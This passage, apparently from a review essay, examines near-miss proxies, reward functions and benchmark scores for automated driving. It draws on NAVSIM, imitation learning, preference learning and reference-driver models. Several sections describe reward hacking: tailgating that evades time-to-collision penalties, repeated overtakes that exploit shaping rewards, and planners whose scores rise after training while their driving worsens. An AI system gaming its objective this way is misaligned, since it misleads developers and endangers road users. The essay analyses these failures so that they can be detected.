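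If one car follows another at a distance of two metres and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car doesn't respond, they collide in 0.7 seconds. The time headway of only 0.1 seconds does reveal this danger, but headway doesn't take into account the speed of the car in front. A gap of 40 metres at 20 m/s is a headway of two seconds whether the car ahead is keeping pace or standing still. If it is standing still, the rear car has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Abouelazm and colleagues report a preference for time to collision in reward functions, because a low value nearly always requires an immediate response and a short headway may not.

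Post-encroachment time is used where paths cross, and measures the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car drives over a spot one second after a pedestrian leaves it, the value is one second, whether the car is moving at walking pace or at 50 miles per hour. If the driver instead makes an emergency stop half a metre short of the pedestrian and moves off five seconds after she has passed, the value is five seconds, which makes the near miss look safe.

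Required deceleration does not account for the road surface. A car 12.5 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s must brake at 4 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is possible on dry tarmac but not on ice.

Hard braking and disengagements reveal a danger only if the car or its operator responds to it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake for them. Disengagements also depend on the operator's instructions and the test roads, so a company can lower its count by telling operators to wait longer before taking over or by testing on quieter roads.

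Researchers have fixed some of these faults. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) use a two-dimensional time to collision, which also works for turning cars. It treats each vehicle as a rectangle, finds the shortest distance between the two rectangles along the direction of their relative motion, and divides by their relative speed. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that proxies of this kind usually consider two vehicles at a time, assume simple motion and apply a fixed threshold, so they can miss dangers that involve several road users or someone hidden from view.

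### From near misses to crash counts

Traffic engineers were counting near misses long before self-driving cars needed testing. They call a near miss a conflict, which occurs when road users come so close that they risk colliding unless one of them changes course. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who recorded conflicts by hand. The simplest way to turn a conflict count into a crash rate is to multiply it by a fixed ratio, but finding that ratio requires crash records.

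Extreme value theory, which hydrologists and meteorologists also use, does without crash records. It estimates how likely a crash is from how the severity of near misses varies:

1. Record the lowest time to collision in each conflict and reverse its sign, so that higher values are worse and a crash is at zero.
2. Keep only the conflicts above a threshold u. If u is −0.8, these are the ones with a time to collision below 0.8 seconds.
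3. Let y be the amount by which a conflict exceeds u, and fit the curve G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which gives the fraction of conflicts that exceed u by no more than y. The number σ sets the spread of the curve, and ξ sets how quickly its tail thins out.
4. Extend the curve to a time to collision of zero, where y = −u. The chance that a conflict in this group becomes a crash is R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

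Liu and colleagues tried this at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each intersection five times, using a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. For intersection d, their combined data gave σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.15 with u at −0.8, which makes R about 0.0035, or one crash in 280 conflicts.

The table compares their predictions of crashes per year with police records for four of the intersections.

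| Intersection | Average of five separate fits | One fit to the combined data | Observed, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.79 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| d | 4.25 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| e | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

With separate fits, the predictions for all five intersections fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate. With combined data, three did.

This result is weaker than it looks because the five intersections had only 17 crashes between them in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the separate fits. The method did identify the most dangerous intersection, which a single guess for all five could not do.

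The extrapolation is also fragile. At intersection b, combining the data changed the prediction from 1.79 to 0.01. At intersection c, the combined curve stops at a time to collision of about 0.23 seconds, so it implies that crashes cannot happen there, although two did.

I also expect the yearly total to be R times the number of such conflicts in a year, since R is the chance for a single conflict.

 

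As printed, however, the formula multiplies R only by the number of observation periods in a year. At intersection d, even one such conflict an hour would mean about 31 crashes a year, not 2.11. The formula also treats every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, which pushes the estimate up, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

Crashes inside the simulation were a far worse guide. Intersection d had 27 in five simulated hours, which scales up to 47,304 a year.

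All of this assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states explicitly. The assumption is plausible for crashes that would have been near misses if the driver had braked slightly sooner, but much less plausible for crashes in which the driver is asleep and never brakes.

### Does hard braking predict crashes?

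In the largest recent study, Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared police-reported crashes with hard braking by cars using Android Auto on about 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. In a month, about 18 times as many stretches had hard braking as had a crash.

Stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The relation was statistically significant in both Virginia and California but much stronger in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in hard braking is associated with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and only 5% more in California. The braking data are from September 2025 and the crashes from the previous decade, so the study can detect only lasting features of a road or its drivers.

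At a merge between two California freeways, the rate of hard braking is over 70 times the state's freeway average, and more than 80 crashes occurred in ten years. Road layout probably explains both figures. Hard braking is therefore useful for finding dangerous roads, but a car that brakes hard less often than others on the same road isn't necessarily less likely to crash.

Li and colleagues cite two principles for validating near misses: near misses should have causes similar to those of crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. Their own study tests only the correlation. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison at eight intersections with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line correlated strongly with rear-end crashes. This result is narrower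 but comes closer to satisfying both principles, because late braking is an obvious cause of rear-end crashes.

Comparing two fleets by their hard braking makes sense only if they drive on similar roads. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), which maps 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events in Milan, cites earlier findings that two-lane roads have more harsh braking than single-lane ones and quiet residential streets have less.

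All of this evidence concerns human drivers, and there is good reason to doubt it carries over to automated cars. A human often brakes hard after noticing a danger late. An automated car may also brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and may hit a real obstacle without braking because the car never detected it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car brakes hard 1,000 times in a million miles, 900 of them for phantom obstacles, and crashes once because it missed a real one. Its developer then raises the confidence level the detector must reach before the car brakes. Over the same distance, phantom braking falls to 300, which cuts total hard braking by 60%, but missed obstacles now cause three crashes.

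### When the proxy becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. A correlation between near misses and crashes is based on drivers who weren't trying to reduce their near-miss count. Training a vehicle to reduce that count favours any behaviour that does so, even if it leaves the danger unchanged.

Reward functions commonly penalise a vehicle when its time to collision (TTC) is below a threshold. The penalty is either fixed or proportional to 1/TTC. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous penalty of this kind with one for actual collisions. A policy can avoid the continuous penalty either by staying well back or by matching the speed of the car ahead from two metres behind, so the reward function scores both as equally safe.

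Reward shaping, which Knox and colleagues found in 13 of 19 papers, can go wrong in a similar way, because a car can collect the extra rewards without driving better. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points and a designer adds one point for each overtake. A car that overtakes a slow van once scores 11. Another car repeatedly drops back and overtakes the van five times. It loses two points for arriving late but scores 10 − 2 + 5 = 13.

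Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step's reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a drive of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, every drive from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is unchanged.

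In the example, suppose the potential is 1 in front of the van, 0 behind it and 0 on arrival, with no discount. A car gains a point by overtaking and loses it by dropping back. On arrival, it loses the point from its final overtake. The car that overtakes once now scores 10 and the other scores 8, which ranks them correctly.

The same cancellation limits what potential-based shaping can do for safety. Suppose the potential is −50 during a near miss and zero otherwise. The car loses 50 points when the near miss begins and gets them back when it ends, so the near miss has no net effect on its score. If the near miss ends in a crash, the car still gets the 50 points back, and only the crash penalty remains. A good potential can still speed up learning, because the algorithm gets a signal as soon as the situation becomes worse. But the designer needs a good idea of which situations are dangerous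 to choose one. The final ranking of policies also still depends on how often each one crashes. The near-miss penalty at the start of this section greatly reduced the data needed because, unlike shaping, it changed the objective.

### The NAVSIM score, term by term

The NAVSIM benchmark, on which Zhao and colleagues tested their planner, scores driving plans against recorded traffic. A planner receives camera and other sensor data from a real scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then drives that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for each scene as

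NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

NC is the collision term. It is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Speed and injury don't affect the value, and some collisions that aren't the car's fault, such as when it is hit while stationary, don't count.

DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays inside. Since NC and DAC multiply everything else, failing either can reduce the whole score to zero.

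TTC is 0 if the time to collision drops below a threshold at any point in the four seconds, and 1 otherwise. The threshold is 0.95 seconds in nuPlan, the benchmark that NAVSIM's score was modelled on, according to *Driving is a Game* (2025). A car following two metres behind another at the same speed scores 1, because the gap isn't closing.

EP, or ego progress, is the distance the vehicle covers along the route divided by the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover, capped at 1. C, or comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

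The weights imply a trade-off between progress and crashes. A car that stays put when it could have moved, and passes every other test, scores 7/12, or 0.58. A plan with full progress scores 1, or 0 if it hits another road user. The indifference calculation from Knox and colleagues therefore favors driving over staying put unless the car crashes in more than 42% of scenes. Smaller gains in progress also offset a lot of crash risk. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that raised the progress term from 87.5%, the human drivers' score, to 91.5%. With full marks elsewhere, that gain would offset one additional collision in about 58 scenes, or roughly one every four minutes of these deliberately difficult scenes.

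That planner, which had exact data on its surroundings instead of camera images, scored 95.8 against 94.8 for the human driver. Its collision term was 99.8%, so it used little of the allowance for collisions. But the gain in progress alone is worth about 1.7 points, more than its entire lead, so scoring higher than a human on NAVSIM is not evidence of driving more safely.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their results on Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts and a car's errors accumulate over a whole route. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the full score, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision term. The collision term barely distinguished the planners, which all scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving, multiplying the score by 0.7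 each time, compared with 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision term, came fifth of eight on Bench2Drive, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. The 0.90 correlation is therefore with another score that rewards progress, and doesn't measure how well NAVSIM predicts crashes.

### Training on the score

Several recent systems use the NAVSIM score or its parts in training, including *FlowR2A* (2026), which builds its rewards from the score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues tested how this kind of training affects planners' driving.

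They began with the original score's failure to measure whether the car is on the correct side of the road. They built 42 pairs of paths that matched closely in everything the score measures, except that one path in each pair ran against the direction of its lane for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

Training a planner on an incomplete score can worsen the behaviour that the score leaves out, but it doesn't always. In ReCogDrive-2B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905, while compliance with driving direction, which the score omits, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both.

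The comfort term hardly helps distinguish one plan from another, because planners failed it in only 0.14% of the evaluations. A simulated controller also smooths each path into something a car could follow before the simulator scores it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the motion that the simulator scored, it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

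Zhu and colleagues then let the planners replan every half second in 288 difficult scenes, once with the simulated controller and once with the car following each plan exactly. The table gives average scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Controller: before | Controller: after | Exact: before | Exact: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
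| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |

Training improved two of these planners when the controller was used but made them much worse without it. When the car followed Qwen-Drive's plans exactly, it left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 after. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27. In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of the trained planner's plans showed the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to postpone the slowdown, with speeds averaging 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment.

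These results show that an improved score can depend on a detail of the simulator, though Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated which part of the smoothing is responsible. The results don't show that Qwen-Drive would leave a real road, because a real car has a controller and can't follow a plan exactly.

Designers can add the missing terms. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM that multiplies the score by terms for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds a term for lane keeping. It also doesn't count a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too, so a car may cross the centre line to pass a stopped van if the human did. The drawback is that violations also go uncounted when the human driver committed them by mistake. Across 83 planners, the new method's scores had a correlation of 0.89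 with scores from a simulation in which traffic reacts, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage version. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) keeps the original score but trains its planner on driving direction separately.

Adding more terms to the formula doesn't solve the problem, though. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with the extended formula, reinforcement learning still raised the scores of both versions of ReCogDrive, even though their lane keeping got worse. A score can also measure the wrong thing. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports that HUGSIM, another driving simulator, scored the path a car planned instead of the path it drove, and replaces the affected terms.

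### Do fewer near misses mean fewer crashes?

The argument that they do has four premises.

1. Most crashes begin as events that the proxy counts as near misses.
2. A change to the policy leaves the fraction of near misses that become crashes about the same.
3. The policy reduces the count by avoiding danger, not by avoiding detection.
4. What holds for common near misses also holds for the rare situations that cause the worst crashes.

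The first two premises are easier to examine as a formula. Crashes per mile equal n·q + c, where n is the number of near misses per mile, q is the fraction that become crashes, and c is the number of crashes per mile without a recorded near miss. Reducing n reduces crashes only if q and c don't rise enough to offset the reduction. The detector with the higher certainty threshold failed because c rose, and the tailgating policy violates the third premise.

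Mobileye objects to the fourth premise because the relation between near misses and crashes may fail in the rare, hard cases that matter most. Suppose that in a million miles a car has 1,000 ordinary near misses, of which one in 2,000 becomes a crash. It also has ten hard ones, of which one in 20 becomes a crash. Each group causes half a crash on average. New software halves the ordinary near misses but handles the hard cases worse, so that one in ten becomes a crash. Near misses fall from 1,010 to 510, but average crashes rise from 1 to 1.25.

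Developers have little data on how their cars handle rare situations. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which 11 rare scenarios, such as a flock of birds crossing the road or a motorcycle out of control, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles of driving. An overall count of near misses would barely change if the car became better or worse at handling these scenarios. Counting near misses separately for each type of situation helps, but only for the types the developer has thought of.

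Proxies may still help predict crashes despite this objection, but a developer needs evidence from the same kind of car in the same operating domain. The evidence must also span software versions, because the developer wants to compare them. Near misses recorded under each version should predict that version's crashes, and investigations should find that the near misses and crashes have similar causes. A large fleet could test this for ordinary crashes. By RAND's figure, measuring the reported-crash rate once takes 51 million miles, so Waymo's mileage would cover about five versions. Deaths are far too rare for such a test, and a proxy that predicts minor collisions may not predict fatal ones.

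Using a proxy as a training target requires more evidence, because its relation to crashes may change during training. The developer has to train a policy on the proxy and then use measures that were not part of the reward to check whether crashes, or at least other signs of danger, decreased. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing for omitted behaviour before training, and afterwards checking that the gains persist under a different controller and with repeated replanning. The developer has to repeat the check after each round of training, since each new policy may raise the score in a new way without making driving safer.

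## Human driving as a guide to acceptable risk

Crash penalties, risk measures and fixed rules all require somebody to specify how much danger is acceptable. Careful drivers make that judgement on every trip without stating it, so a developer might try to learn it from them. The car could copy their actions, or the developer could infer from those actions what the drivers value. The developer could also ask people to choose between two drives, or write a model of a careful driver and use it as a standard for the car.

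### What copying a driver leaves out

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy π on recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that a human took in it. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s), which falls as the policy gives the human's action a higher probability. The formula does not include the outcome of the action or the danger of the situation.

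Suppose the policy heads one degree to the right of the human's course. At 15 m/s, the car drifts half a metre in two seconds. This is harmless on an empty road, but it halves the gap if the human passed a cyclist with a metre to spare. If the policy is equally confident in both places, the loss is the same. Some policies also learn how much drivers vary, so the error counts for more beside the cyclist if people steer more precisely there. But that extra weight depends on how consistent drivers are, not on how much harm a mistake would do.

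Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people drive differently from one another and that the same person doesn't always make the same choice, so no policy can match the recordings exactly. Small errors can then build up until the car reaches situations that the recordings hardly cover. *OPTED* (2026) aims to fix this problem. Suppose a policy has a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. It spends an average of 0.1 steps off course per drive if it always recovers by the next step, but about five if it never recovers because no recording shows how.

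Recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries from dangerous situations because good drivers seldom get into them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner that failed behind a slowing car, and attributes the failure to a shortage of training examples from the dangerous moments before a stop. Recordings of ordinary drivers contain more dangerous situations but also more bad driving, and *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) found examples of bad driving in the data behind the NAVSIM benchmark. A developer who keeps only the recordings of careful drivers removes most of the recoveries along with the bad habits.

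In DAgger, a well-known remedy, the current policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data. This supplies examples of recovery, but the car has to get into dangerous situations first, so that part of the training has to happen in a simulator.

### Adding a reward to imitation

In 2022 a team mostly from Waymo tested whether a simple reward could supply the missing dislike of crashes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million training segments of ten seconds. Their policy maximised

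expected total reward + λ × average log π(a|s),

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward was zero unless the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and grew more negative from there. Where the policy had plenty of human examples, imitation guided it, and in unfamiliar situations it depended mainly on the reward.

Lu and colleagues found hard scenes by training a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of the data. In closed-loop imitation, the policy is trained in simulation to end up in the same situations as the human driver, instead of only matching single actions.

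| Training method | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method cut failures by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. Over all scenes it did no better, and it covered less distance. The other vehicles in the simulation repeated their recorded movements, so they could run into a car that drove more slowly than the human had. Lu and colleagues found this in 15 of the 40 failures they examined for the combined method, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

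A failure rate of 2.8% per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes, so none of these policies was close to ready for the road. Lu and colleagues also had to choose λ by trial and error. Because λ determines how far the car may depart from human driving to avoid a collision, the designer is again setting a trade-off by hand.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy mainly by having it drive among copies of itself in simulation. They used human recordings only to keep its choices close to those of people. They tested it in 10,000 new nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic.

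| Human driving used in training | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 52 days, imitation with closed-loop tuning | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the car left the road about twice as often. The data also slowed the car, which took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38. The share of at-fault collisions that involved a speed change above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

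Papers on other systems that combine imitation and reward report gains of a similar size. *RAD* (2025) reports a collision rate one third that of imitation-based planners, and *RAD-2* (2026) reports that the at-fault collision rate in dangerous simulated scenes fell from 26.4% with an earlier planner to 9.2%.

This doesn't show that the policy has learned how much risk people accept. In Cornelisse and colleagues' reward function, the car gains one point for reaching its destination and loses one for a collision. If a crashed car never arrives, Knox and colleagues' comparison with staying parked favours driving unless more than half of all trips end in a crash. The policy crashes far less often than that because in most nine-second scenes a skilled car can both arrive and avoid a collision. The scenes don't test whether it would wait behind a van for a minute and a half to avoid a one-in-a-million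 risk.

### Working out what drivers value

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover that preference by searching for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice.

Suppose overtaking the van is worth one point to a driver, the penalty for a crash is r points, and the chance of a crash is p. She should overtake when p·r is less than 1. The recordings show that she pulls out when the nearest oncoming car is 400 metres away but not when it is 300 metres away. If p is one in a million at 400 metres and one in 100,000 at 300 metres, we can infer without observing a crash that her r lies between 100,000 and a million.

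The recordings don't contain p, however, and her behaviour determines only the product p·r. If the true chances are ten times lower, the same choices imply an r between one million and ten million. The product would be enough for a car with exactly her chances of crashing, but an automated car responds faster and makes different mistakes, so specifying its objective requires r itself. The method also can't distinguish a driver who underestimates the danger of a short gap from one who doesn't much mind crashing, because both make the same choices.

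Quite different rewards can also fit the data. A driver with no dislike of crashes, but a strong dislike of crossing the centre line when an oncoming car is within 350 metres, would make the same overtakes. The two rewards lead to the same driving on every recorded trip, but to different driving when a child runs out and the only way round her is across the line. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all actions equally good. An algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among these rewards, and when the data contain no crashes, those assumptions largely determine the crash penalty.

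The closed-loop imitation method in Lu and colleagues' comparison is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and its failures fit this account. Of the 40 failures they examined, 16 were light collisions with something beside the car, twice as many as for the combined method. They suggest that the policy was insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it had no explicit penalty for them.

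### Asking people to choose between two drives

A developer can also ask for preferences directly. People watch two drives, A and B, and pick the better one. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total reward of a drive. If three people in four prefer A, its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Training adjusts the reward function until its predictions match the choices, an approach that *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes for ethical decisions in driving. The attraction, as *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) explains, is that people can often put two things in order when nobody can give either a reliable score.

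Drivers who take over from an automated car also supply comparisons, since the path they take is one they prefer to the car's. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trained a driving system on such takeovers and tested it in five kinds of difficult scene. The success rate was 70.9% for the original system, 75.3% for a version that only copied the takeovers, and 81.6% for one that learned from the drivers' preference for their own path. In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original system braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a stop.

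Takeovers mostly involve dangers that a person can see. A one-in-a-million risk is harder to judge, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) illustrates why with two drives. In one, a car stays behind a slow driver. In the other, it overtakes legally and gets further along the road. Nothing goes wrong in either, so a rater's choice depends partly on how much she trusts the car to get back into its lane. Her choice again reflects the product p·r, which combines her estimate of the risk with her dislike of it.

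If raters knew the risks, a small number of their choices would provide a lot of information. Suppose two overtakes save the same time, but one has a crash probability of one in a million and the other one in 100,000. With a crash penalty of 50,000, their average rewards differ by 0.45 points, so 61% of raters should prefer the safer one. About 200 answers would be enough to detect that preference, compared with millions of recorded overtakes. But if both overtakes just look safe to the raters, they will split evenly, and more answers won't help.

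People can surely tell that a two-metre gap at speed is more dangerous than a 40-metre one. But a developer cannot check whether they can also tell a one-in-a-million crash risk from a one-in-100,000 risk, because that would mean comparing their choices with the true crash rates of the two manoeuvres, which the developer does not know.

How researchers collect preferences adds to the difficulty. The 21 participants in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared drives in seven scenarios, shown as simplified views from above. *DriveJudge* (2026) used choices made by the language model GPT-4 and checked by humans, and dropped the pairs with no clear winner, which left 862. Dropping them makes sense for testing a scoring method, but people's tolerance for risk would show in close calls between time and safety. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) covers unusual events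 better, with 4,021 segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Its score measures how closely a planned path matches the paths that raters preferred, so it still depends on their sense of the danger.

### The careful driver as a written standard

Regulators and companies have also built computer models of careful drivers. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver". The simulations cover three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

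The regulation contains two such models, and both can only brake. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe how they respond to a car cutting in. The competent and careful driver model follows fixed steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in all.
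3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.
4. It reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and holds it.

If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. So the collision counts as unpreventable if the gap is less than 21 metres when the other car leaves the centre of its lane.

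The fuzzy safety model brakes in proportion to the danger rather than using a single threshold of this kind. It checks whether the other car is likely to enter the automated vehicle's path and estimates how serious the danger is, so the vehicle can slow gently before an emergency develops.

Olleja and colleagues ran both models through 38 real cut-ins from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In every case the human driver had avoided a crash by braking.

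| Response compared with the human driver | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't respond | 4 | 0 |

They conclude that the first model isn't as competent as its name suggests and that the second seems overly careful. The test is somewhat unfair to the first model, because a sample of near misses includes only drivers who avoided a crash, and some of them may have been lucky. Still, the model crashed in three of 38 events in which real drivers didn't, and that is a low standard for a machine.

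The choice of model also changes which crashes count as the car's fault. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated collisions in simulated city traffic and checked whether a reference driver would have avoided them. The fuzzy model avoided 88.7% of the collisions, a Japanese careful-driver model 79.7%, and Mobileye's RSS 97.1%. All three models avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. For the other 24%, whether the car was at fault depends on the model. The generator aimed for avoidable collisions, so these figures don't describe ordinary crashes, but the disagreement would matter to anyone seeking approval for a car.

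Waymo uses a more demanding reference driver, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. It is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger, which no real driver can always manage. Its response times come from a model fitted to recordings of human drivers. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome, though a person would have to choose without knowing which would turn out best.

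In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the NIEON model replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's surprising move, and it reduced serious injury risk by 84%. This supports Waymo's claim that the model represents high-quality driving, although Waymo built the model and some of its details depend on expert judgement.

Waymo's test requires its system to do at least as well as NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, but not in every single scenario. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so passing the test doesn't show how often the system would crash on the road. The test also covers only conflicts that another road user starts.

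### When a careful human would still crash

If the car in the earlier example cuts in 10 m/s slower and 17 metres ahead, the competent driver in the regulation's model hits it at a closing speed of nearly 8 m/s (17 mph). An automated car that brakes equally hard but responds in half a second matches the other car's speed with 2.5 metres to spare. Under the model, the collision is unpreventable, so an automated car that responded as slowly as the human could hit the other car and still meet the standard.

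What a human could have done makes no difference to the people in the other car. The automated car can brake sooner with almost no drawback, so the negligence test that Kraus and colleagues favour would require it to. One objection is that if each car must do the best it can, a developer who fits better sensors takes on a stricter duty than a rival who doesn't. Regulators could avoid this by holding every car to the same reference, based on what good machines can reliably do.

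The car's own objective can be stricter than the approval test. A reward function can penalise every collision, including those that no human could have prevented. Under a British proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would require a system to be free of unreasonable risks as well as to avoid preventable collisions. This requirement might cover a crash that a machine could easily have avoided but a human could not.

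Comparing a car with a reference driver can also excuse too much if the comparison starts too late. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child outside an elementary school during morning drop-off, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports. The child had stepped out from behind a tall SUV and had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The Robot Report notes that this is hard to verify because Waymo released no video.

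If both would have braked at 8 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 miles per hour means the car started braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the human would have. That is a real advantage, but the comparison presumably has the human approaching at the same speed as the car. On the same assumptions, and with a response time of up to half a second, the Waymo car would have stopped short of the child if it had been going 16 miles per hour instead of 17. The human, reacting later, would have had to be going about 13. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might well have been going that slowly. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that federal investigators planned to examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution for a school zone.

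## Training on simulated danger

A simulator can supply the crashes that driving records lack. The developer has to choose which crashes to simulate and how often, and both choices affect how cautiously the trained car drives.

### Altering recorded scenes

The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic around the car the policy drives. Most recordings are uneventful, so developers alter them, usually by bending the path of a nearby vehicle towards the car.

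Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, point out a weakness of this approach. Unless the other vehicle is already close, it has to drive with unrealistic aggression or it never becomes a threat. Their own method starts from the crash and works backwards:

1. A neural network trained on recorded traffic estimates where other vehicles are likely to be around the car at each moment, and how fast they are likely to be going.
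2. The method picks the moment when the likely speeds vary most, because such variation is associated with collisions.
3. It adds a new vehicle at the likeliest nearby position and slides it until it touches the car.
4. A second network reconstructs the new vehicle's path backwards from the point of contact, taking the surrounding traffic into account at every step.
5. The method replaces each movement with the nearest one from a library of physically feasible movements.

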